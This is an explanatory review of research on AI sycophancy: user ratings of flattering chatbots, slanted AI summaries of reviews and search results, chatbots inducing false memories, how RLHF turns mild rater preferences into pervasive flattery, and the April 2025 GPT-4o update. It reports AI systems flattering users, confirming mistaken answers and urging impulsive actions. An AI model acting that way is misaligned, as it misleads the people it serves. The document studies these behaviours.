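None of these experiments tested whether people knowingly prefer false answers to true ones. That would require telling participants which chatbot had been right and then asking which one they wanted to keep. Some questions, such as whether to phone first after an argument, have no established correct answer, so a person who picks the chatbot that agrees with them has not chosen a false answer over a true one. Even the imagined quarrels could be judged only against popular opinion about good behaviour, and participants did not know what that opinion was.

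Some people may prefer the agreeable chatbot because they believe it. Comments in Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest this, since people who call a chatbot "honest" presumably think they are getting an honest opinion. If so, they are mistaken about its accuracy, which a warning or a second opinion might correct. Others may recognise that the chatbot is partial and want its company anyway. The reasons Ibrahim and colleagues collected fit this explanation better, because people who chose the sycophantic chatbot talked about understanding and seldom singled it out as the most objective. A warning would have less effect on them because they already know the chatbot is partial.

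Applying these findings to summaries takes some care. In a conversation about a quarrel, the user supplies the facts and the chatbot mostly adds a judgement. The closest equivalent in Dana's case is "What a superb comeback!", which also judges facts she already knows. The experiments give some reason to expect that she would rate this version higher than one that called her run disappointing. They provide much less evidence about how she would rate the invented rain, because none of them asked people to choose between a true and a false account of something they remembered.

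Dana also did not ask her app for an opinion, whereas the participants in these experiments had brought a problem to discuss. The critical chatbot therefore contradicted a position they had taken, sometimes over several rounds. An accurate summary that mentions two walking breaks doesn't contradict Dana, and she may find it far easier to accept than criticism of how she treated a friend.

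## Does more flattery win more approval?

People tend to rate an agreeable chatbot above a critical one. Most experiments that made an agreeable chatbot even more agreeable found no further gain, and a few found a loss. The losses are mostly in trust and appear when the flattery is easy to spot.

### Turning up the flattery

Besides the rigorous assistant and the default, Naveed and Fain tested two sycophantic versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The milder one had to affirm the user's view before raising any concern, and the stronger one could never say that the user was wrong. All four scored about 53% or 54% on general-knowledge questions with no user pushing for an answer. Large differences appeared only when the simulated user applied pressure.

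The researchers then had 200 people each talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, and rate that version on five-point scales. The table shows these ratings alongside two test results: accuracy after pressure, and how often each version accepted a user's assumptions without questioning them.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Accepted the user's assumptions | Respect, compared with rigorous | Satisfaction, compared with rigorous |
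|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 81.9% | 20.3% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 50.5% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The strongly sycophantic version was 51 points less accurate than the default, but its ratings were not reliably better. Only the default reliably beat the rigorous version on trust, by 0.52 points.

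The study could have missed a small gain. Each version had only about 50 raters, and the default's average satisfaction was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The default was also already so flattering that it was hard to exceed. In a separate test, the researchers compared each version's feedback on a piece of work with and without a remark that the user really liked it. When the feedback differed, the default was more positive with the remark 94.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic version and 65.2% for the rigorous one.

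It is less clear why people disliked the rigorous version. Besides skipping unnecessary praise, it was instructed to keep its replies short and to point out flaws even when nobody had asked. It also seems to have unsettled some people, who became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the default. Because agreement and tone varied together, a more polite rigorous assistant might have closed the gap.

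The raters also never saw the errors behind the accuracy figures. Someone who saw an assistant abandon a correct answer might have given the assistant a lower rating.

In a second study, the researchers tested whether flattery made people's work worse. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of AI feedback. Those with the rigorous assistant added about 15 words on average, while the others added 7 to 9. A model graded the emails without information about which assistant each writer had used, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final versions between groups. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points in every group, on a scale from 0 to 5.

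The emails may have been too easy for a difference to show, since nearly two-thirds of the writers described their English as advanced. All four assistants also had the same extra instructions to help improve the draft, which may have made the sycophantic ones more critical than usual. The writers did not rate their assistants, so the result is about whether flattery does harm, not whether users like it.

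A much larger experiment gives better evidence that approval levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people in the United States each make ten decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger or how much tax somebody owed. Before most decisions, they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products. The other had the same instructions, plus a request to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

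Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this could be chance. These differences are tiny, but with about 10,000 conversations, the study would probably have detected any sizeable preference for more flattery. Participants had some reason to answer carefully, because the researchers acted on the stated choice for a random 1% of them. The model mattered more than the flattery, since people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

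Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", beyond which more validation makes people less satisfied. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models they tested. But they did not test a less sycophantic version, which people might have liked even better. Participants also earned a bonus for a correct answer in many of the decisions, which gave them a reason to want information, while someone asking about a break-up may have more use for comfort.

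### Where ratings start to fall

Yu and Rau covered a wider range, from open criticism to adulation. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write replies to people in conflicts at work or in private life, at five levels of validation:

| Level | Tone | Position on the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective, challenging | Questions it |
| Neutral | Restrained, impersonal | Takes no side |
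| Affirmative | Polite, mildly warm | Supports it within limits |
| Sycophantic | Strongly approving | Sides with it |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive, deferential | Glorifies it |

After screening, the researchers had ratings from 501 people for the private conflicts and 502 for the work conflicts. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how trustworthy, competent and warm the AI seemed. They also rated how sycophantic it was, for example whether it was "just telling me what I wanted to hear".

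Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell at the two sycophantic levels. The fall was most visible in conflicts at work and disputes over tasks. Perceived warmth peaked at the affirmative level in most conditions. In private conflicts about relationships, however, it rose again at the most sycophantic level, perhaps because people hurt by a friend welcome even excessive support.

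Perceived sycophancy increased especially sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic levels, which is also where trust began to fall. That suggests people trusted the AI less once they noticed the sycophancy. But the tone and the degree of agreement changed together from level to level, so the fall could be a reaction to either. Participants also judged replies to written scenarios, not to their own problems. Nobody asked them whether they were satisfied or would use the AI again, and people can trust a chatbot less but still return to it.

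It is hard to place today's models on this curve. Yu and Rau had ten models respond to 20 real conflicts and then score all the replies for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, each averaging above 4.3 out of 7. But in an earlier test, AI raters used the scale differently from people, so these scores can't be compared directly with the human ratings.

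An older experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), measured what people did as well as what they felt. Carro gave 100 people three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever answer they proposed. Everyone had to consult the assistant on the first question but could ignore it afterwards. Of the 50 people using the standard version, 47 consulted it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 using the agreeing version.

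Even the figure of 29 may overstate their trust, because following an assistant that repeats your own guess requires no trust. Carro told half of the participants the correct answer after each question and did not tell the rest. Sixteen of those who weren't told used the agreeing assistant throughout, but 15 of them said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. On a trust questionnaire given before and after the task, scores for the agreeing version fell reliably only among people who had learned the answers.

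Carro describes the assistant's agreement as highly exaggerated, and excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, in some cases because the assistant had given accurate answers instead of agreeing. An assistant that repeats a user's guess about Napoleon is also plainly useless, whereas one that agrees with an opinion about plastics can still supply arguments for it.

### When compliments and agreement combine

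Researchers have to vary praise and agreement separately to find out whether people react to one or the other. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, did this with 224 people who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either complimented the user or kept to a neutral, professional style. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

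| Chatbot's tone | Presented both sides | Shifted to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem about half a point less authentic, but made the neutral one seem 0.38 points more authentic. Compliments made a chatbot seem more authentic if it presented both sides and less authentic if it agreed.

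The participants' comments suggest that compliments made people question why the chatbot agreed with them. In the group that received both compliments and agreement, 26 people expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, without compliments, doubted that it was programmed to agree and thought it did so because "I was making good points".

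Sun and Wang use a statistical model to link these results to trust. People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so the combination of praise and agreement lowered trust indirectly. The estimated effect on trust in the chatbot's expertise is small and barely distinguishable from zero. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already distrust a chatbot may be quicker to call it insincere.

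The flattering chatbot also had some advantages. Agreement left people less irritated and less resistant, whatever the chatbot's tone. Compliments strengthened their sense of dealing with a social being, which was associated with greater trust. A chatbot that both agrees with people and compliments them may therefore please them while also seeming fake.

The study covered one topic, and the conversations lasted about six minutes on average. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the chatbot that gave compliments 4.97 out of 7 on qualities such as warmth and encouragement, and the neutral one 4.81. That small difference makes it less certain that the compliments themselves were responsible.

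Other studies had similar results, though. In Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined quarrels, taking the user's side raised moral trust less when the reply was friendly. In Rehani and colleagues' two samples, flattery and eagerness to please were associated with lower trust and with less intention to use the chatbot (correlations of −0.18 and −0.23). Enthusiasm was associated with more intention to use it (0.29 and 0.32).

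Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to intention to use (0.01 and 0.07). Agreement could still matter. If approval rises with agreement and then falls, as Yu and Rau found for trust, the rise and fall can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

### Agreement, respect or flattery that goes unnoticed

A simple preference for agreement would explain why people disliked Naveed and Fain's rigorous assistant, and why a small majority chose the sycophantic chatbot from the three that Ibrahim and colleagues offered. It would not explain why the most agreeable assistant didn't receive the highest ratings. People may want only a certain amount of agreement, and default models may already supply it. This would also explain why Hall and Hart's participants liked the default about as much as the validating chatbot, but not why compliments turned agreement from an advantage into a drawback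 in Sun and Wang's experiment.

Perhaps people want respect and will accept disagreement that comes with it. The rigorous assistant fell furthest behind the default on respect (0.78 points, compared with 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust). Yu and Rau's affirmative replies did well by being polite and supportive without fully taking sides. Some of Sun and Wang's participants enjoyed being challenged by a complimentary chatbot, including one who liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

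However, Naveed and Fain measured respect by asking whether the AI had treated the participant's viewpoint respectfully. Some people may regard any disagreement as disrespectful, in which case the question partly measures agreement. Respect also can't explain why Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot seemed more authentic when it agreed than when it presented both sides, since neither version was rude. It also doesn't explain Cheng and colleagues' finding that people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, even when the researchers controlled for tone.

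The remaining possibility is that people like agreement until they notice it. This fits the "yes man" comments, the distrust among Carro's participants and the point at which trust fell in Yu and Rau's ratings. It also fits the Strava users who enjoyed the praise until they realised they got it for every workout, and Eun-Ju Lee's finding that flattery made people more suspicious of a computer's answers.

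Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic assistant is a difficult case because participants did not detectably penalize it. They may not have noticed the flattery, since they exchanged only about three messages per topic with the assistant, and agreement with a reasonable opinion on plastics looks much like ordinary conversation. The questionnaire had no question about whether the assistant seemed to be flattering them, so it is impossible to tell whether they missed the flattery or didn't mind it.

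Some people notice flattery and still don't mind it. Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed compliments that they knew were unrelated to their performance. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, in which people were presumably aware of it. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour, and only 1.3% reported a problem with trust. One user wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." People rarely mention trust unprompted, so some of the others may also have distrusted ChatGPT.

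Yu and Rau's participants trusted affirmative replies more than critical ones, even though they found the affirmative ones more sycophantic. They seem to have accepted moderate validation as polite and objected only when it was excessive.

On balance, the idea that people notice the flattery explains the falls in trust better than the other two explanations do, but it explains little about enjoyment. It also doesn't explain the low ratings of critical assistants, which probably reflect a dislike of contradiction, curtness or both. Trust fell most clearly among people who read scenarios or other people's chats, or who met deliberately exaggerated flattery. In the two studies where people discussed their own opinions or decisions with less blatant flatterers, extra sycophancy did little or no harm to their view of the chatbot. People may find flattery harder to notice when it is aimed at them.

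Flattery is easy to spot when an app calls every one of Dana's runs "a superb comeback." An app that reports "Continuous run" and omits her walking breaks is more like Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot that agreed with the user, which was one of the two versions people found most authentic.

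## Do readers notice a slanted summary, and does it change what they do?

Readers may not suspect a flattering summary written in a neutral tone, and so may act on it. Chatbots that take people's side in a quarrel make them less willing to apologise, but those chatbots give advice rather than only describing something, as a summary does. Researchers have also tested summaries by changing their slant and measuring what readers thought, intended or chose afterwards.

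Most of these summaries were about products, health controversies or other people. They could favour one side without flattering the reader, so they are evidence about slant in general. Someone like Dana's physiotherapist, reading about an unfamiliar headlamp, can't tell what the summary has left out.

The experiments also measure both how reliable people say a summary is (stated trust) and how far it changes their opinions or choices (influence). The two are easy to confuse, and people may not be aware of a summary's influence on them.

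### Product reviews that became more positive

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six language models summarise Amazon reviews and broadcast news interviews. Another model then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the two classifications differed in 26.42% of cases.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports roughly this figure as the result for reviews alone, but the figure combines reviews and interviews. Averaged across models, the results are 22.4% for reviews and 30.5% for interviews. Some of the apparent changes were probably mistakes by the classifying model, which matched customers' star ratings for 92% of a test sample.

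Most of the changes were modest. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, breaks them down for four models. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which doesn't fit the claim in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models "lean positive". Only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

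The researchers used this rare kind of summary to test whether a change of sentiment affects buying. Seventy people read either original reviews or summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. The original reviews were neutral or negative, but the summaries were positive. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that people would pay 4.5% more for the same product.

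According to the paper's abstract, people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary. This is a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60%. The best-known figure from Cheng and colleagues' study of chatbots is also in percentage points.

A badly distorted summary can therefore have a large effect on people who rely on it. The effect of ordinary summaries must be much smaller, because so few of them are this distorted. The choices were also hypothetical, and the reported comparison was between original reviews and altered summaries, so some people may have preferred a product because a short summary is easier to read than a full review. A third group with faithful summaries would have separated the effect of the distortion from the effect of easier reading.

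### Where the 60% hallucination figure comes from

Some coverage of the study reports that AI "hallucinated" 60% of the time. That figure comes from a separate test that involved no products or summaries. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly attributes it to researchers' questions about the products.

In that test, models judged whether descriptions of political news were true. The events happened after the models' training ended, and each true description was paired with a false one stating the opposite. The published figure of 60.33% matches the average rate at which three small models failed to recognise the true descriptions. Llama 3 8B failed on 25% of them, Llama 3.2 3B on 65% and Phi-3 mini on 91%. Phi-3 mini rejected almost everything, so it did very well at spotting the false descriptions.

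The same three models failed on about 55% of true stories from before their training ended, so they didn't fail mainly because the events were new. These results don't show how often a model invents something when it has a review to summarise. The models were also small or old even when the paper appeared, and current ones could do much better on both tests.

### One-sided summaries in search results

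A much larger experiment tested summaries of public controversies. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results, with four emphasising benefits, four emphasising harms and four neutral.

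About four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary used only information from the 12 results, so its slant came from what GPT-4o selected.

Afterwards, participants used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the product or practice, their intention to use it and their support for a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people towards its own position, compared with people who saw no summary.

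| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

When the researchers analysed both kinds of summary together, they found effects on all three outcomes. Analysed alone, the summary of benefits reliably changed only attitudes. This doesn't establish that warnings are more persuasive than good news, because the differences between the two summaries' effects were small enough to be due to chance.

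Placing the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. The effects were modest, but a single paragraph moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation on a page that also presented the other side.

Participants could not open the results, and they answered the questions right after looking at the page. Someone with a real decision to make might read further, and the effect might fade within days. But many people only glance at a page of search results, as these participants did.

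Readers of the two summaries did not differ reliably in their stated trust or in their wish to switch such summaries off. The only difference in ratings was that people found the summary of harms more useful. The similar trust ratings don't show that readers missed the slant. Nobody read a balanced summary, so readers may have noticed the slant in both versions and trusted both a little less.

People who said they generally trusted AI tended to move further towards the summary's position on most outcomes. The summary of benefits also had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic. Xu and colleagues measured both trust and familiarity after people had seen the page, so the page may have affected some of the answers.

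### When readers also see the original reviews

Shoppers can often scroll down from a summary to the reviews behind it. In *First Impressions* (September 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested how much that helps. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog lead, a baby's changing table and some bin bags. After reading the seller's description, half the participants read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first.

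The researchers reversed the judgements in Amazon's own AI summaries, so that a camera with fast autofocus in one version had slow autofocus in the other. The reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable, and each participant saw every combination of summary and reviews. After each stage, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

People generally moved towards the summary's judgement, but the size of the move depended on what it said and when they read it. The statistical model that Wang and colleagues report implies these average changes in attitude:

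| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

A positive summary had little effect even when it came first, possibly because people had just read a description written to sell the product, so their opinions had less room to rise than to fall. This gives some reason to doubt that a glowing summary always has a large effect, but it doesn't contradict the UC San Diego study, where the other group had read a lukewarm or hostile review.

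When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews had more influence on people's attitudes. Only 22.5% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read reviews that conflicted with the summary, compared with 46.2% after they read a summary that conflicted with the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Reading the original material can therefore correct a false impression, but this experiment required everyone to read it, whereas shoppers may stop at the summary.

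Participants consistently rated reviews as more helpful than summaries, although the summary sometimes changed their judgement more. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance" and argue that people often underestimate how much summaries affect them. Averaged over all the products, though, summaries did not influence participants more than reviews did.

A ranking of helpfulness is also an imperfect measure of what people know about their own reactions. A shopper might change their mind because of a summary and still find the reviews more helpful, because the reviews explain what went wrong with the camera. Reading order also complicates the comparison, because when the summary and the reviews agree, whichever comes first has most of the effect. Asking people which text had changed their mind would have been a better test.

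### A clinician's summary and an AI's

A summary of a medical consultation is closer to a text about the reader's own affairs than anything in the shopping or search experiments. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, showed 275 people in Australia part of a simulated conversation between a doctor and a woman who cares for her grandmother. The participants then read two short summaries of it, one by GPT-4 and one by a practising general practitioner, without being told which was which.

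| Question | Chose the AI summary | Chose the clinician's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which better captures the key issues? | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| Which is more empathetic or patient-centred? | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Which would you prefer to receive? | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| Which did an AI write? | 53.8% | 46.2% |

People's guesses about authorship were close to chance. They explained their guesses mainly by style, such as a text seeming to follow a template or sounding emotionless, and rarely pointed to clinical errors.

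This finding about style concerns guesses about authorship, so it doesn't show that people ignore the facts when judging a summary's quality. When explaining which summary was better, participants also mentioned content. Some liked the AI summary for concentrating on the main issues, while others preferred the clinician's for its greater detail. Style did matter to judgments of empathy. People noticed that one summary used more names and had a warmer tone, and one participant pointed out that the clinician wrote that the grandmother "suffers from" dementia where the AI wrote "has".

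The AI summary may also have been more faithful. In the conversation that participants read, the doctor describes the dementia as severe and the grandmother as increasingly frail. The AI summary includes both facts, which the clinician's summary omits. The clinician's summary also gives the granddaughter's age, which doesn't appear in that part of the conversation. So people may have preferred the AI summary partly because it was more accurate, and their choice isn't evidence that they favour pleasant wording over facts.

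People's general opinions of AI were a poor guide to which text they chose. About 76% agreed that AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information, 42% said that suspecting AI authorship would lower their trust in a summary, and 88% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI summaries first. Yet most of those who correctly identified the AI summary still thought it captured the issues better and was more empathetic. These views can be consistent, since someone can worry about AI errors and still like a particular text that seems to contain none.

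The comparison used one pair of summaries and one short conversation, so the percentages are weak evidence about medical summaries in general. Neither text flattered anyone, and Zhou and colleagues did not plant an error to see whether people would catch it.

### Can a false account change what people remember?

People who read about their own lives can compare the text with their memories, but this protects them only if the text doesn't change those memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime, then divided them into a control group and three groups that answered questions about the video. One of the three answered through a survey, one through a scripted chatbot and one through a chatbot run by a language model. Five of the questions were misleading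 because they assumed something that had not happened.

The language-model chatbot also confirmed people's wrong answers, so it is an example of both sycophancy and misleading questioning. People who used it formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. Its misleading questions misled them 36.4% of the time. A week later, they had just as many false memories and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

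In a second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot increased them more. A misleading summary can therefore distort memory without any conversation, even when the reader has just read the original.

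Neither experiment tested people's memories of their own lives. People remember a video of strangers or an article seen once much less strongly than something they lived through, and the researchers planted the false details deliberately. The experiments make it plausible that an embellished account could alter someone's memory of their own life, but they don't show that it does.

Older research without AI comes closer to that question. In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) gave 24 people short written accounts of four events from their childhood. Relatives supplied three, and the researchers invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping centre. Seven people said at first that they remembered the invented event, fully or in part. However, participants believed the story came from a relative who knew what had happened, and a fitness app or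 chatbot doesn't have that authority. The event had also supposedly happened many years earlier, so failing to remember it gave them little reason to reject it.

The invented scenes in Renze's AI-written memoir are of the same kind, but nobody appears to have tested whether reading such scenes changes the memories of the person they describe. Researchers could have people keep a record of an ordinary week, give them an AI account of it with one invented detail, and ask them a month later what they remember. Comparing flattering details with neutral ones would also show whether people adopt a false memory more readily when it makes them look good.

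Timing would probably matter too. Dana would catch the invented rain if she read the account the next morning, but if she first read it a year later, she might have forgotten the weather and have no reason to doubt the account.

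## How does user approval make models more flattering?

Developers train models on what people liked, so people's reactions to one summary can shape the summaries that others get later. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can in principle turn a slight preference for flattery among raters into a model that flatters nearly every time. In practice, the extent of the effect depends on what the raters reward and what else goes into the training.

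### From votes to a reward score

Suppose a developer wants better workout summaries. A model writes two summaries of the same run, and a person picks one. The developer collects many such choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any summary a numerical score.

The scores have to predict the votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as widely used, the chance that summary A beats summary B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

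> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two summaries have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. As the gap between their rewards grows, the higher-reward summary's chance gets closer to 100%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from the odds that this summary wins, since the gap equals the natural logarithm of those odds.

The first model then writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Training for reward alone could push the first model towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the exact optimum of this trade-off, where each summary's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied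 by e^(reward ÷ penalty weight).

### How 60% of votes can become 98% of summaries

In a hypothetical example, the model writes a faithful summary of Dana's run half the time and a flattering one the other half. The flattering summary wins 60% of the votes. Its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so its reward is higher than the faithful summary's by ln(1.5), about 0.405.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering summary by e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1). This equals 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The odds were even before, so they are now 58 to 1, and the flattering summary appears about 98% of the time. Other values give these results:

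| Votes for the flattering summary | How often it appears, penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

A weight of 1 reproduces the votes, and a weaker penalty exaggerates them.

The example assumes only two candidates, a reward model that has learned the votes perfectly, training that reaches the exact optimum, and no other influences on the reward. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The result also depends on how often the original model wrote the flattering summary. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the share to about 37%, and if it never did, the share would stay at zero.

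The summary that wins more votes becomes more common, whether or not it is flattering. If a third summary, warm but accurate, beat the flattering one in 60% of votes, it would end up 58 times as common.

A single score also hides disagreement between people. A 60% vote for flattery could mean that everyone slightly prefers it, or that six people in ten always choose it and four never do. The reward gap is the same in both cases. In the second case, nearly everyone gets the flattering summary after training, including the four in ten who never chose it.

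### Do raters reward agreement?

Early evidence that raters favor replies that agree with the user comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views, then calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

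The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user's mistake with replies that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

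The 95% figure probably overstates how much agreement raises a reply's score. Each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no detail, so the reward model may have scored the sycophantic replies higher for their polish. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up.

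Optimising for the reward had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 replies to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes both rose. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage began, so approval can't be its only source.

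Shapira and colleagues found similarly mixed results in public reward models. For each factual question on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting high-scoring replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

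Their analysis also implies that the strength of a preference matters, because the formula uses the logarithm of the odds. Nine comparisons in which agreement wins 60% of the votes add 9 × 0.405, or about 3.6, in its favour. One comparison that it loses by 99 to 1 adds 4.6 against it. If raters almost always reject an invented scene when they catch it, a few such cases could outweigh many mild wins for flattery.

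### A weaker preference than it first seemed

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore separated justified from unjustified agreement. It used an AI grader to examine three sets of preference data, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data from the 2023 study.

| Preference data | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
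|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The researchers call this preference weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Yet excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in Dana's example. A preference that looks weak in the data can therefore still have a large effect after training. The effect depends largely on whether the reward model learns to favour agreement with users who are right, or agreement in general. The Meta study does not show which it learns, because the researchers did not train models on the three datasets.

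The datasets differed in whether raters preferred responses that agreed with users who were wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Users' unsupported claims about themselves most resemble the subject of a flattering summary. Raters in Community Alignment leaned against validating these claims by 7.7 points, and the other two datasets had too few examples to judge.

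Who rates the replies may explain some of these differences. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Dana is in a similar position when she rates a summary of her own run, although she also knows better than any outside rater whether she stopped to walk.

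### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

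In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

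A small change in the balance between rewards can make a model more flattering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal lowers a flattering summary's score by 0.5 and the thumbs-up signal raises it by 0.405. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the flattering summary appears 28% of the time. If the developer gives the thumbs-up signal a third more weight, the share rises to 60%.

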